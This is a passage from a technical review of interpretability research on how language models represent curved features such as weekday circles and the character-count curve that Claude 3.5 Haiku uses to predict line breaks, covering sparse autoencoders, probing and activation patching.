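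This procedure groups similar atoms, so it works only if the SAE has already broken up the circle. In a ring of m atoms centred on the origin, neighbours have a similarity of cos(2π/m), which exceeds 0.5 once there are more than six atoms. A chain of similar neighbours then links the whole ring. The four atoms of the exact code have similarities of 0 or −1, so the procedure would never group them.

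For GPT-2 small, they used an existing SAE with about 25,000 atoms, sorted the atoms into 1,000 clusters and inspected roughly half of the clusters. They found circles for weekdays, months and the years of the twentieth century. For Mistral 7B, they trained an SAE with 65,536 atoms, linked each atom to its two nearest neighbours and dropped any link with a similarity below 0.5. This gave about 2,700 clusters, of which they inspected roughly 2,000. They found weekdays and months again, with extra points for "weekend", between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter", between December and January.

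Inspecting thousands of plots is slow, so they also turned their definition of an irreducibly multidimensional feature into two numerical tests. For a cluster's points y in a plane, with coordinates a and b after a rotation, the tests measure

```
separability index = minimum over rotations of I(a; b)
mixture index      = maximum over v and c of
                     P( |v·y + c| < ε · rms(v·y + c) )
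```

I(a; b) is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing one coordinate reduces uncertainty about the other. The separability index is close to zero if some rotation makes the coordinates independent. No rotation does this for a circle, so the index stays high.

The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit into a narrow band across the plane. The band's half-width is a fraction ε (here 0.1) of the points' root-mean-square distance from its centre line. If a cluster consists of two directions that are never active together, at least half the points are zero along one of them, so the index is at least 50 per cent. If the seven days of the week are equally common and form a regular heptagon, the band can hold only two of them, so the index is 29 per cent. A circle should therefore score high on separability and low on mixture.

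Engels and colleagues combined the two scores into one ranking of the 1,000 GPT-2 clusters. Weekdays came 9th, years 15th and months 28th. When they combined the scores differently, weekdays and years hardly moved, but months fell to 105th. The tests can therefore produce a shortlist, but someone still has to recognise what the points represent. The researchers could not tell why they found so few circles. The models may contain few of them, the clustering may miss them, or most multidimensional features may need more than two dimensions.

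### Grouping atoms by when they fire

Bhalla and colleagues argue that an atom's direction often doesn't reveal which group it belongs to. Atoms that capture the same subspace may be nearly perpendicular, and atoms that tile distant parts of the same shape may also have little similarity in direction. They took the top three atoms for each of three concepts (colours, weekdays and temperature) and compared five measures of how closely atoms are related. Neither cosine similarity nor the ordinary correlation between coefficients separated the concepts. The groups were clearest when atoms were compared by how often one fires when another does, or by using a statistical model called the Ising model. The test was small, with only nine atoms, and Engels and colleagues' circles show that cosine similarity sometimes works.

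The Ising model comes from the physics of magnets. Here it describes only whether each atom is on (s = 1) or off (s = −1), and gives each pattern of activity a probability

```
P(s) ∝ exp( sum of Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ over all pairs + sum of hᵢ sᵢ )
```

The number hᵢ accounts for how often atom i fires overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ describes how atoms i and j are related once the activity of every other atom is known. It is positive if they tend to fire together, negative if they tend to exclude each other, and zero if they are independent. Two atoms can be correlated because both tend to fire with a third, even if their coupling is zero.

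The signs of the couplings indicate how the SAE has represented a shape. Captured shapes have positive couplings within the group, because the same atoms fire for every value. Shattered shapes have negative couplings because, for example, the Monday atom is off whenever the Tuesday atom is on, and diluted shapes have a mixture of both signs. Bhalla and colleagues therefore group atoms by the strength of their couplings, regardless of sign, and keep a group only if its coefficients vary mainly along a few dimensions.

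On the artificial data, this search recovered the shapes even from SAEs that had not captured them. In Llama-3.1-8B, it found groups for temperature, colours and political bias without prior information about them. It also found a shape that the researchers had not looked for, which tracks how much measurement error and imprecision a scientific text describes. The researchers do not report finding the weekday circle with this search, although the colours include a circle of hues.

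They describe the method as a workaround. Atoms that respond to several unrelated things make it harder to see which atoms fire together, and the groups can be no better than the tiling that produced them. Dilution, which they found in Llama, is the hardest case because its mixed couplings don't form well-defined groups. The number of pairs is also a difficulty, since a dictionary of 32,768 atoms has about 537 million.

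### Do larger dictionaries help?

A larger dictionary could make the problem worse if the SAE uses the new atoms on shapes it has already found. Michaud and colleagues analysed this with a simple model of how an SAE divides its atoms among features. They assume that the i-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to 1/i^(1+α), and that the loss on a feature with n atoms is proportional to 1/n^β. A large α means rare features are very rare, and a small β means each additional atom still improves the reconstruction of a feature the SAE already covers.

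If α is smaller than β, the number of features found grows in proportion to the number of atoms, N. If β is smaller than α, it grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). For example, with α at 0.5 and β at 0.05, a dictionary ten times as large finds about five times as many features. In one simulation, only the most common feature was curved, and each of the others needed a single atom. With β far below α, an SAE with 100 million atoms found just 3 million features.

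Michaud and colleagues do not know whether real SAEs behave like this. The firing rates of atoms in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, suggest an α of 0.5 to 0.7, while a more speculative estimate, based on how language models scale, gives 0.07 to 0.34. On spheres of six to eight dimensions, β was about 0.05, and 10,000 atoms were not enough for the loss to level off. A circle uses far fewer atoms, because its loss levels off after dozens.

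Their strongest evidence against the pessimistic case comes from shapes whose radius varies. When they trained SAEs on points at distances between 0.5 and 2 from the origin, the loss stopped improving at about two atoms per dimension, which for a circle is the four-atom code that reconstructs it exactly. Real circles may well vary in radius too, since Engels and colleagues saw intensity appear as radius. The encoder probably explains why varying the radius matters. The SAEs in this experiment used ReLU or JumpReLU, which switch an atom on above a fixed threshold, so an atom that covers a narrow arc at one radius covers a wider arc at a larger one. A TopK encoder is less sensitive to radius because it ranks the atoms instead of using a fixed threshold.

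The Llama results don't match this favourable case, even though they include ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs. Michaud and colleagues trained each SAE on a single shape, but an SAE for a language model has to represent thousands of features together, so the toy result may not carry over.

They also looked for signs of very fine tiling in Gemma Scope and found few. In some SAEs, between 10 and 100 atoms had a similarity above 0.97 with their nearest neighbour, but in the one SAE they checked closely, those neighbours never fired. This check would miss coarser tiling, because neighbouring atoms in a ring reach a similarity of 0.97 only when the ring has at least 26 atoms.

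### Different runs, different atoms

If an SAE's atoms were the model's own units, training it again from a different random start should produce the same atoms. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that it often doesn't. They paired the atoms of two SAEs one to one and counted a pair as shared if both the encoder and decoder directions had a similarity of at least 0.7. In an SAE with 131,000 atoms for an MLP in Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent were shared. The figure was 42 per cent for a smaller SAE on Pythia-160M, and about 35 per cent of atoms appeared in only one of nine runs. SAEs with an L1 penalty were more consistent than TopK SAEs. Many of the unshared atoms had clear interpretations, so being interpretable doesn't show that an atom would appear in another run.

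More training data helps an SAE settle on particular atoms, but slowly. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B, the share of strictly matched atoms was 2 per cent after 5 million tokens and 29 per cent after 50 million. Reconstruction quality was already close to its final level by then, so good reconstruction doesn't mean that the atoms have settled.

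Bhalla and colleagues suggest that curved shapes explain part of this instability, because an SAE can tile the same shape in many equally good ways. On a circle, rotating all the atoms of a ring by the same angle leaves the average loss unchanged, and so does rotating the four atoms of the exact code. The starting point of training therefore determines which version appears.

For a single circle, though, this effect is too small to leave many atoms unmatched. Two sets of four evenly spaced atoms can be offset by at most 45 degrees, which gives a similarity of 0.707, just above the usual threshold. Larger sets match more closely. Atoms would go unmatched if one run used 4 atoms for the circle and another used 32, or if the shared subspace had many more dimensions.

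Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found evidence that SAEs from different training runs share large subspaces. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and measured how often each atom had a close match in the other runs. The average was about 75 per cent, but one group of atoms almost never had a match. Together, these unstable atoms spanned much the same subspace in every run, so the SAEs had learned different axes for it.

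That subspace has hundreds of dimensions, so the finding doesn't show that SAEs reliably recover a particular plane. Many of the unstable atoms also responded to punctuation or word fragments, and removing them changed the model's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable atoms. Gerasimov and colleagues did not test whether weekday atoms are stable.

### What is lost when the pieces are separated

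Bhalla and colleagues argue that fragmentation doesn't destroy the geometry, because an SAE that reconstructs the activations well must still encode the shape in its coefficients. On the weekday circle, the two coordinates are weighted sums of the coefficients, so anyone who knows which atoms belong to the circle can recover it by computing those sums. When they compared different SAEs on the same concept, the coefficients implied closely matching positions along the shape, even though the atoms' directions matched poorly.

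The argument holds for shapes that the SAE reconstructs. But an SAE that explains 85 per cent of the overall variance could still lose a small circle in the other 15 per cent, so researchers have to check the reconstruction for each feature.

Many researchers treat each atom as a complete concept when they label atoms or use them for steering, and this causes problems. Suppose an SAE has captured the weekday circle with four atoms, with Monday on the u axis. The atom that points along −v has a coefficient of 0.97 on Saturday, 0.78 on Sunday and 0.43 on Friday, and is off on the other days. An automated labelling system would probably call it "weekend", although it is only half of one axis of the circle. In a shattered code, the label "Wednesday" would be accurate, but it would not show that the atom belongs to a cycle or which days are next to it.

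Steering with one atom can also give the wrong result. If a researcher adds the Wednesday atom at full strength to an activation for Monday, the two unit vectors sum to a point at Tuesday's angle, 51.4 degrees from Monday, with 1.25 times the normal radius. Tripling the strength brings the angle to 84 degrees, still short of Wednesday's 102.9, and increases the radius to almost three times normal. To move the activation along the circle, the researcher has to reduce Monday's atom while increasing Wednesday's, which requires knowing that the two atoms belong to the same group.

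## How was a rotation found in a production language model?

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed example so far in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, which traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model from Anthropic, predicts line breaks. They started from sparse features like the atoms of an SAE, reconstructed the underlying curves, and found attention heads that rotate one curve relative to another.

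### A word that may not fit

Source code, emails and court rulings often have a maximum line width, so a model trained on them learns to predict where lines end. It receives only tokens, with no character counts or picture of the page. In one test prompt, the limit is 50 characters, and the unfinished last line, which ends in "also called", has 42. The next word should be "aluminum", but adding it and a space would take nine characters and bring the line to 51, so the model should predict a newline. In another version, the next word is "tin", which fits on the line.

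To predict a newline correctly, the model needs the number of characters on the line so far, the line width, the difference between them and the length of the next word. Gurnee and colleagues removed the newlines from ordinary prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters, so they knew the count and the width at every token. By the third line of a text, Haiku predicted newlines in the right places at every width.

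### Starting with the wrong variables

The researchers first tried using only probing and patching, and made little progress. They started with one-dimensional linear probes, and probed for some quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a mixture of token position and line width. They did not yet know that character count and line width were separate variables, or that the model stored the width only at newline tokens.

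The researchers found the right variables using an attribution graph, which shows which atoms are active on one prompt and how strongly each excites or inhibits the others. The atoms came from the 10-million-atom dictionary of a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that covers several layers at once. On the "aluminum" prompt, atoms for the previous line's width and for the position in the current line activated atoms for the distance to the limit. The distance atoms and atoms for the planned word together activated atoms that predict a newline.

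Dozens of atoms in the graph seemed vaguely related to newlines, but reading the passages that activated them did not reveal how they differed. Their roles became clear only when the researchers measured each atom's average activity at every character count in the re-wrapped text.

### The counting curve

Ten atoms tracked the character count, each responding to one stretch of the line. Two were active on the word "called". One responds to counts of about 35 to 55 and the other to counts of about 45 to 65. Dictionaries of different sizes produced very similar sets of atoms, unlike the unstable atoms described earlier. Gurnee and colleagues suspect this is because the start of the line gives the tiling a fixed reference point.

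Because the activations of neighbouring atoms rose and fell in turn, the researchers looked for an underlying curve. They averaged the residual stream after layer 2 for each count from 1 to 150 and applied PCA. The first six components captured 95 per cent of the variance. The averages formed a rough helix in the first three components and a more complicated twist in the next three. The ten atoms alone reproduced this curve closely.

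A linear probe for the character count reached an R² of 0.985, so a researcher who used only this probe could have concluded that the model represents the count along a straight line. The count is also approximate, since probes trained to choose among the 150 possible values had a typical error of five characters.

To test whether the model uses the curve, the researchers set the six-dimensional subspace to zero in an early layer. Predictions became much worse only where the next token was a newline. At the last two tokens of the "aluminum" prompt, they also replaced the average activation for a count of 42 with the average for other counts. Changing only these six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

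Several attention heads build the curve together. Each important head in the first layer attends to the last newline for the first few tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. It uses this pattern to make a rough estimate of the line's character count, assuming about four characters per token and adjusting for longer or shorter ones. Each head's output lies almost on a ray, and the sum of these outputs forms a curve. Five first-layer heads predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads in the first two layers reach 0.97.

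### Turning one curve against another

Newline tokens carry a second curve, which represents the line width. An attention head can compare the count with the width because its score is the dot product of a query from the current token and a key from the newline. Gurnee and colleagues found "boundary heads" whose weights rotate the count curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width.

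A single circle is enough to show how this works. Put count i at an angle of 2i degrees and width k at 2k degrees. Without any turn, the dot product is highest when i equals k, at which point the line is already full. To respond when n characters are left, the head turns the count by a further 2n degrees:

```
score = cos( 2(k − i − n)° )
```

With n = 8, a count of 42 moves from 84 to 100 degrees. A width of 50 also lies at 100 degrees, so the score is 1. A count of 72 on an 80-character line gives the same score, so one fixed angle works for every width. The formula resembles the one for rotary position embeddings, but the network learned this rotation. The angle doesn't depend on the input, unlike the angle of the rotation in modular addition.

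If the model stored the count and the width as lengths along single directions, the dot product would multiply them, so the score would grow with both numbers and not peak at any particular distance from the end.

However, the peak on a single circle is very broad. Adding frequencies sharpens it, as in modular addition. The table compares one circle with the average over three circles, which have one, two and three times its frequency. Each of the three is rotated by the equivalent of eight characters, which is 16, 32 and 48 degrees respectively.

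| Characters left | One circle | Three circles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| 43 | 0.34 | −0.43 |
| 73 | −0.64 | 0.02 |

### Why the curve ripples

The extra dimensions of Haiku's curve have the same effect as those in a sum of three equal circles, though the curve is not exactly such a sum. With 150 perpendicular directions, the model could keep all the counts perfectly distinct, but it would use up many dimensions. On a single line, it would have to crowd the counts together or give the largest ones enormous activations. A curve that bends repeatedly keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable using only a few dimensions.

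Gurnee and colleagues derive the shape from an idealised loop of points, each similar to its neighbours and perpendicular to all the others. This loop needs about as many dimensions as it has points. The best approximation in fewer dimensions keeps only the largest Fourier components of the similarity pattern, so similarity falls below zero as points get farther apart and then rises again, as in the last column of the table. They call this "ringing" and found it in the average activations, the atoms and the probes. The softmax, which turns scores into attention weights, makes these small rebounds mostly harmless.

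The Fourier form also makes the twist possible, because a linear map can slide a sum of circles along itself by turning each circle through its own angle. It can't generally do this to an arbitrary curve. On Haiku's curve, Fourier components explained at most 10 per cent less variance than the same number of principal components, so a sum of circles approximates the curve well.

Searching for a flat ring is misleading when the curve is rippled. In the three-circle example, each circle's plane contains a third of the variance. A circular probe with the right period would fit one circle perfectly but not detect the other two. Haiku's curve also has two ends, because a character count doesn't return to its starting point, so even a complete plot wouldn't show a closed ring.

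### From distance to decision

One boundary head can't measure the distance precisely. The first head that Gurnee and colleagues studied gives similar outputs whether 5 or 17 characters are left. They predicted that there must be more heads, because a single head's output was almost one-dimensional. Two other heads in the same layer use different offsets, and their outputs change most where the first head's changes little. In the sum of the three outputs, the distances are evenly spaced along a curve, and two dimensions hold 92 per cent of the variance.

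Removing this two-dimensional subspace again harmed mainly the newline predictions, and substituting a different distance changed whether the model broke the line. These interventions replace positions on the curve but do not change the heads' angles. The evidence for the rotation itself comes from the weights, which align the two curves at an offset, and from the heads' attention, which peaks at the distances expected from the weights.

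Near the end of the network, the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next word lie in almost perpendicular subspaces. A flat boundary can therefore separate the words that fit from those that don't. With eight characters left, "tin" fits because it takes four characters including the space before it, while "aluminum" takes nine and falls on the other side of the boundary. In 91 per cent of comparisons on real text, a position that needed a newline scored higher on this boundary than one that didn't. Some errors occur because the model predicts the wrong next word.

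The account also led to a successful prediction. Some of the counting heads attend to the string "@@" in records of code changes, where a line count may restart. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the line's length, the string drew these heads' attention away from the newline and disrupted the model's prediction. Most of the 180 other two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect.

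### Looking for the mechanism in open models

In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) repeated the first part of the study on seven open models, using text wrapped at 150 characters, and found similar curves in most of them. The table shows five models. For each, the best layer is the one where a linear probe for the count performed best, and the variance is that of the average activations at that layer.

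| Model | Best layer | Probe R² | Variance in first three components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0.79 | 97.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 11 | 0.87 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 0.85 | 95.3% |
| Pythia-410m | 6 | 0.72 | 97.4% |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.36 | 78.8% |

GPT-2 also did poorly at the task. Its largest version predicted 19.7 per cent of the newlines correctly, while the much smaller Pythia-410m predicted 63.8 per cent, so exposure to wrapped text probably matters more than model size.

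In the open models, unlike in Haiku, the count was never clearest in the first two layers, and three components were usually enough, compared with six in Haiku. The open models may keep a coarser count, since their probe scores were lower, and a coarser count would need fewer ripples. Using a single line width may also have simplified the curve, since Gurnee and colleagues had combined many widths. In Llama, the points Sinii and Balagansky plotted in the first two components go round once every 155 characters. That is close to the 150-character range of the data, so the period may reflect the choice of text.

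They did not intervene or examine attention heads. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) also found a helix in three components at layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B, and they did intervene. Removing those components greatly increased the model's errors, while removing three random dimensions had almost no effect. They then trained the model only to bring its activations closer to an ideal helix, without training on its output. The average line-break error fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters. When they copied only the improved helix coordinates into the original model, the error fell only to 12.9, so the training must also have improved something outside the helix.

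The best evidence for the twist in an open model comes from a different task. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct for sentences with a given number of words. They found three "countdown heads" in layer 18 that respond most strongly at different distances from the end. In prompts containing random strings of equal length, the heads' keys encoded the length of an earlier string and their queries encoded the position in the current one. The keys and queries each lay on a curve, and the two curves lined up best when the position equalled the length. When they replaced the activations at the ends of the earlier strings with those from shorter strings, the model usually predicted an earlier end. Two of the three authors also led the Haiku study, so this is not a fully independent replication.

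Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, looked for similar geometry in bracket depth, indentation, table positions and number size. Bracket depth and table columns gave nearly one-dimensional curves in three models, but number size gave no orderly curve. They also scored how much each head "twists" a representation. For indentation, the highest score was 0.80 in Qwen3-4B and between 0.21 and 0.33 in two Gemma models. But the score measures how much a head changes the relative distances between points, so a pure rotation, which preserves all distances, would score zero. These results therefore neither support nor contradict the alignment found in Haiku.

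### A comparison that doesn't use the curve

Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the larger of two two-digit numbers. The model's number representations at layer 13 visibly curve, but changing the activation along one direction was enough to change the answer, so the model does not seem to use the curve for this task.

An attention head in layer 14 copies the first number to the second number's position, where the two add up:

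```
x = f₁(y₁) v₁ + f₂(y₂) v₂
```

The directions v₁ and v₂ are nearly perpendicular, and f₁ and f₂ are functions of the numbers y₁ and y₂. In the plane spanned by v₁ and v₂, a straight line separates the cases where y₁ is larger from those where y₂ is larger. MLP neurons in layer 14 compare the numbers within limited ranges, and neurons in layer 15 combine the results into a single direction that encodes the answer. Replacing only the two coordinates in the plane had about as much effect as replacing the whole residual stream at that position.

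Finding the larger of two numbers requires only a score that rises with their difference, which two straight directions can supply. Haiku's task is different because its boundary heads have to respond at a particular distance. Haiku's final decision, whether the next word is longer than the remaining space, is also a comparison and has a flat boundary.

Hindupur and colleagues show that changing these directions in Qwen is enough to change the answer, but not that the model has no other way to compute it. They found some of the directions with a search that optimises for an effect on the output, and such a search can pick up shortcuts. They also limit their claim to ordered quantities that don't repeat, so it doesn't cover weekdays.

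A model may also use different parts of a curve for different operations. Hindupur, Fel and Ba (2026), in *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations*, trained a one-layer attention model to report the largest number so far in a sequence. The model represented numbers along a curve, and one direction with 70 per cent of the variance carried their order. Replacing a number's position along that direction with that of a larger number changed which token the model selected in 40 per cent of relevant cases, but almost never changed the number it reported for that token. Swapping everything except that direction changed the reported number 92 per cent of the time and rarely affected the selection. The model is tiny, so this shows only that such a division is possible.

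### What the investigation took

Gurnee and colleagues doubt that they could have understood the mechanism without the sparse features, but they had to work out for themselves how the features formed curves. They guessed which variable each family of features tracked, built data to test the guess, and examined the attention heads one by one. They say this approach takes a lot of researchers' time, and they describe their result as an existence proof rather than a general method.

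The work was easier because Haiku performs the task well and a short program can compute the right count for every token. Researchers could therefore average the activations at each count and plot the curve, which they couldn't do for a concept without a known numerical scale. The work also required access to Haiku's weights and a very large dictionary trained on its activations. Anthropic doesn't publish the weights, so outsiders have had to look for the mechanism in other models.

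Even with these advantages, the account does not explain how Haiku combines several earlier lines into one estimate of the width, or how it handles words that span several tokens. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) examined a broader range of text and found that one of the heads that compute line width also links the parts of long words and of years. In "1776", for example, it attends from "776" back to "1". The researchers tried each year in turn and found that the head does this strongly only for 1000 to 1986.

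## Does a circular arrangement mean that the model computes with a circle?

Haiku's boundary heads depend on the shape of the counting curve, while Qwen seems to compare numbers without using the curve they lie on. Weekdays and months are the best-studied examples of what models do with circles. Since 2024, several groups have moved activations around these circles or swapped activations between tasks, mostly in 8-billion-parameter Llama models, and have reached different conclusions. To judge their evidence, we need to know what a circle would look like in a model that never calculated with it.

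### Circles that come from the text alone

Word-embedding models learn vectors whose dot products reflect how often two words occur near each other, compared with chance. Karkada and colleagues observe that, for the names of months, this quantity depends only on how far apart the two months are in the year. A table of such similarities is circulant, meaning each row is the row above shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of every circulant matrix are waves. Each frequency has a cosine and a sine with the same eigenvalue, and together they put the months on a circle, even though word-embedding models do no arithmetic.

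For example, suppose that each weekday has a similarity of 1 with itself, 0.6 with the days next to it, 0.3 with days two away and 0.2 with days three away. The eigenvalue for frequency k is

```
λ(k) = 1 + 1.2 cos(2πk/7) + 0.6 cos(4πk/7) + 0.4 cos(6πk/7)
```

This gives 1.25 for frequency 1, 0.44 for frequency 2 and 0.20 for frequency 3, and each value occurs twice. After the average vector is subtracted, the two frequency-1 components account for 66 per cent of the variance. A plot of the first two principal components therefore shows a regular heptagon with the days in calendar order, although nothing in the example adds days.

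Karkada and colleagues found that similarity in real text falls off roughly exponentially with distance in time, so the slowest wave is the largest and the faster ones add ripples. Removing every sentence that mentions two months does not destroy the circle, because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the reverse. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

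Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, obtained the same circle by compression. They listed which of 10,000 common words occurred in each passage of Wikipedia and trained an autoencoder to compress each list into 1,000 numbers and then reconstruct it. The learned vectors for the months formed a circle in calendar order. This arrangement helps with compression because related words help to reconstruct one another. If "December" is present, for example, its vector helps reconstruct "Christmas". When the autoencoder could use more than 1,000 numbers, the months' vectors became nearly perpendicular and the circle disappeared.

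The result also holds for symmetries other than cycles. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) proves that if a group's operations leave the co-occurrence statistics of a set of words unchanged, the learned vectors consist of entries from the group's irreducible representations. For musical chords, this explains the "circle of fifths" in learned embeddings. Irreducible representations can therefore appear in learned vectors even when the training task doesn't require combining group elements.

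A model of text should therefore have a circle of months whether or not it ever adds months, so finding the circle is weak evidence that the model calculates with it. GPT-2 has circles for both weekdays and months, yet Engels and colleagues found that it correctly answered only 8 of 49 questions about adding days, when guessing would get about 7 right.

Prieto and colleagues contrast this with modular addition. They trained a small network on pairs of numbers, with each pair appearing only once. The data contained no correlations that could produce a circle, so the task must have created it. The network's accuracy was 94 per cent when they kept only the circular directions in the embedding, and 3 per cent when they removed only those directions. In a language model's training text, months have cyclic statistics and also occur in calendar arithmetic. The model could learn the circle from word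 statistics and then calculate with it, so the circle's origin doesn't show whether the model computes with it.

### Waves that PCA finds in any smooth sequence

Principal component analysis can produce waves even from data with no cycle. The neuroscientist Maxwell Shinn called these waves "phantom oscillations". In *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, a commentary on Shinn's paper, Dyer and Kording (2023) warn that such methods pick out particular statistical features of the data, which may not match the most intuitive explanation.

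Principal components can also be waves when the data have no cycle. For example, consider seven values in a sequence with two ends, where each value differs from the one before by a step of fixed length, perpendicular to all earlier steps. The sequence never repeats or turns back, but its k-th principal component is still proportional to cos(πk(i + ½)/7), where i is the position in the sequence, from 0 to 6. The table compares this example with the cyclic one above.

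| Component | Seven values in a cycle | Seven values in a sequence |
|---|---|---|
| First | one wave, 33% of variance | half a wave, 63% |
| Second | one wave, 33% | one wave, 17% |
| Third | two waves, 12% | one and a half waves, 8% |
| Fourth | two waves, 12% | two waves, 5% |

If the first component of the sequence is cos θ, the second is cos 2θ, so plotting one against the other gives an arch. Someone expecting a ring could mistake the arch for part of one. Karkada and colleagues derive a similar pattern for historical years and confirm it in word vectors trained on Wikipedia, where the years form an open, rippled loop.

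The principal components may also help tell the cases in the table apart, because a cycle gives pairs of components with the same frequency and equal variance, while a sequence with two ends doesn't. In Llama-3.1-8B, Gupta and colleagues found that the two components of the weekday plane held 13.5 and 11.5 per cent of the variance, which is nearly equal. The weekday circle is therefore unlikely to be an artefact of PCA, although it could still be a by-product of word statistics.

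### Changing the starting day

Engels and colleagues were the first to test whether language models use these circles. Their prompts had the form "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of the 49 weekday questions and 125 of the 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. Both models did very poorly on the same problems written as plain modular arithmetic, such as 5 + 3 modulo 7.

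The researchers trained a circular probe on the first five principal components of the activations at the weekday or month token. They then moved the activation to another day's position on an ideal circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all the prompts. The only information left about the starting day was its position on the circle. In early layers, this edit shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation with one from a prompt about the new day.

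They also placed the activation at points inside and outside the circle in layer 5 of Mistral 7B. The answer depended on the point's angle, as expected if the angle encodes the day. The plane found by clustering SAE atoms worked nearly as well as the probe's plane at layer 8, and transferred better to other layers. At layer 6, for example, changing the activation in the SAE plane still had a strong effect on the answer, while changing it in the plane of the probe trained at layer 8 had almost none.

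The interventions show only that the models read the starting day from the circles, which is weaker than Engels and colleagues' claim that the circles are the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks.

### Moving the answer

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, looked instead near the end of the calculation. They gave Llama-3.1-8B similar questions and averaged the activations at layer 28, four layers before the last, over all questions with the same answer. They drew a smooth closed curve through the seven averages and another through the model's average output probabilities, which also form a loop because the model gives some probability to the days next to its answer.

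They first compared the two curves without intervening. Distances along one correlated with distances along the other at 0.99 for weekdays and 0.89 for months. With straight-line distances between activations, the correlations were 0.89 and 0.53. The 0.99 shows only that the days are about evenly spaced on both curves. The researchers supplied the calendar order, and any two closed curves with seven evenly spaced points in the same order would have a correlation of exactly 1.

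The steering experiments provide stronger evidence. Wurgaft and colleagues moved the activation from one day to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line. Along the curve, probability passed through the intermediate days in order. Along the straight line, it jumped between days that are not neighbours, and near the middle of the path unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any day. They also measured how far the outputs strayed from the model's normal ones. For weekdays, the score was 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along the straight line. For months, it was 0.36 and 1.09.

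These jumps suggest that the representation has more than two dimensions. If each day's score were a dot product with a direction in a plane, even a straight path from Monday to Thursday would pass through the sectors where Tuesday and Wednesday score highest. The extra dimensions could carry the faster waves that Karkada and colleagues predict.

In a reverse test, Wurgaft and colleagues searched for activations that would make the outputs move smoothly from day to day. For weekdays, the resulting path followed the activation curve more closely (R² = 0.77) than a straight line did (R² = 0.42).

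They also assigned ordinary words to the squares of a 5-by-5 grid and prompted the model with a random walk over it. The activations formed a sheet with the grid's layout, and moving along one axis of the sheet left the position on the other almost unchanged. The model can't have learned this arrangement of words from its training text, so a model can also build such a shape while it reads a prompt.

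By layer 28, however, the model has already computed which day to name, so moving that activation shows how the model represents its answer and turns it into probabilities, but not how it computed the answer. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that all their experiments manipulate the output directly and leave the intermediate steps to future work.

### Six plus eight is fourteen

Feucht and colleagues studied those intermediate steps in the same model. For offsets of up to one full cycle, Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 82 per cent of questions about months, 92 per cent about weekdays and 97 per cent about hours. Most of its errors came when the answer passed the end of the cycle, as in two months after December. This is a hint against rotation, because in a rotation the step from December to January is the same as the step between any other two consecutive months.

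They located the calculation with a method called distributed alignment search. It looks for a small set of perpendicular directions that carry one variable, such as the starting month. If these directions are the columns of a matrix R, the patched activation is

```
h' = h + R Rᵀ (h_source − h)
```

The patch changes only the part of the activation within the chosen directions. For example, the researchers patch the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April". If the directions carry the starting month and nothing else, the model should output December, which is two months after October. The search adjusts R until these patches produce the expected answers, and the researchers then test R on other prompts.

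Just before the MLP of layer 18, at the final token, the researchers could patch in a different starting value or offset with more than 95 per cent success. Just after it, success for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, and they could patch the answer instead. Ordinary addition followed the same pattern in the same layer, even though they ran the search separately for each task. At the final token, a circular probe could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, well after the model had combined its inputs. The probe used only the first five principal components, so this result alone doesn't rule out a smaller circle at layer 18.

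Patching between tasks gives more decisive evidence. When Feucht and colleagues patched the activation for "6+8=" into a month question, the model tended to answer February, the month that 14 corresponds to. When they patched from "six months after August" into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to answer 14. Position on a month circle can't distinguish 2 from 14, because both are February. At layer 18 the model did distinguish such numbers, since prompts whose sums were 9 and 21 led to different numbers, although both mean September.

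The transfer was imperfect. Patches from month questions gave the expected sum in just over 60 per cent of cases, counting answers that were too large by exactly 100. Patches from addition into the calendar tasks succeeded at least 40 per cent of the time. Even when the model had answered a month question wrongly, such as twenty months after October, the patch gave the correct sum in 63 per cent of cases. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum, 30 in this example, into a month.

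### Circles with other periods

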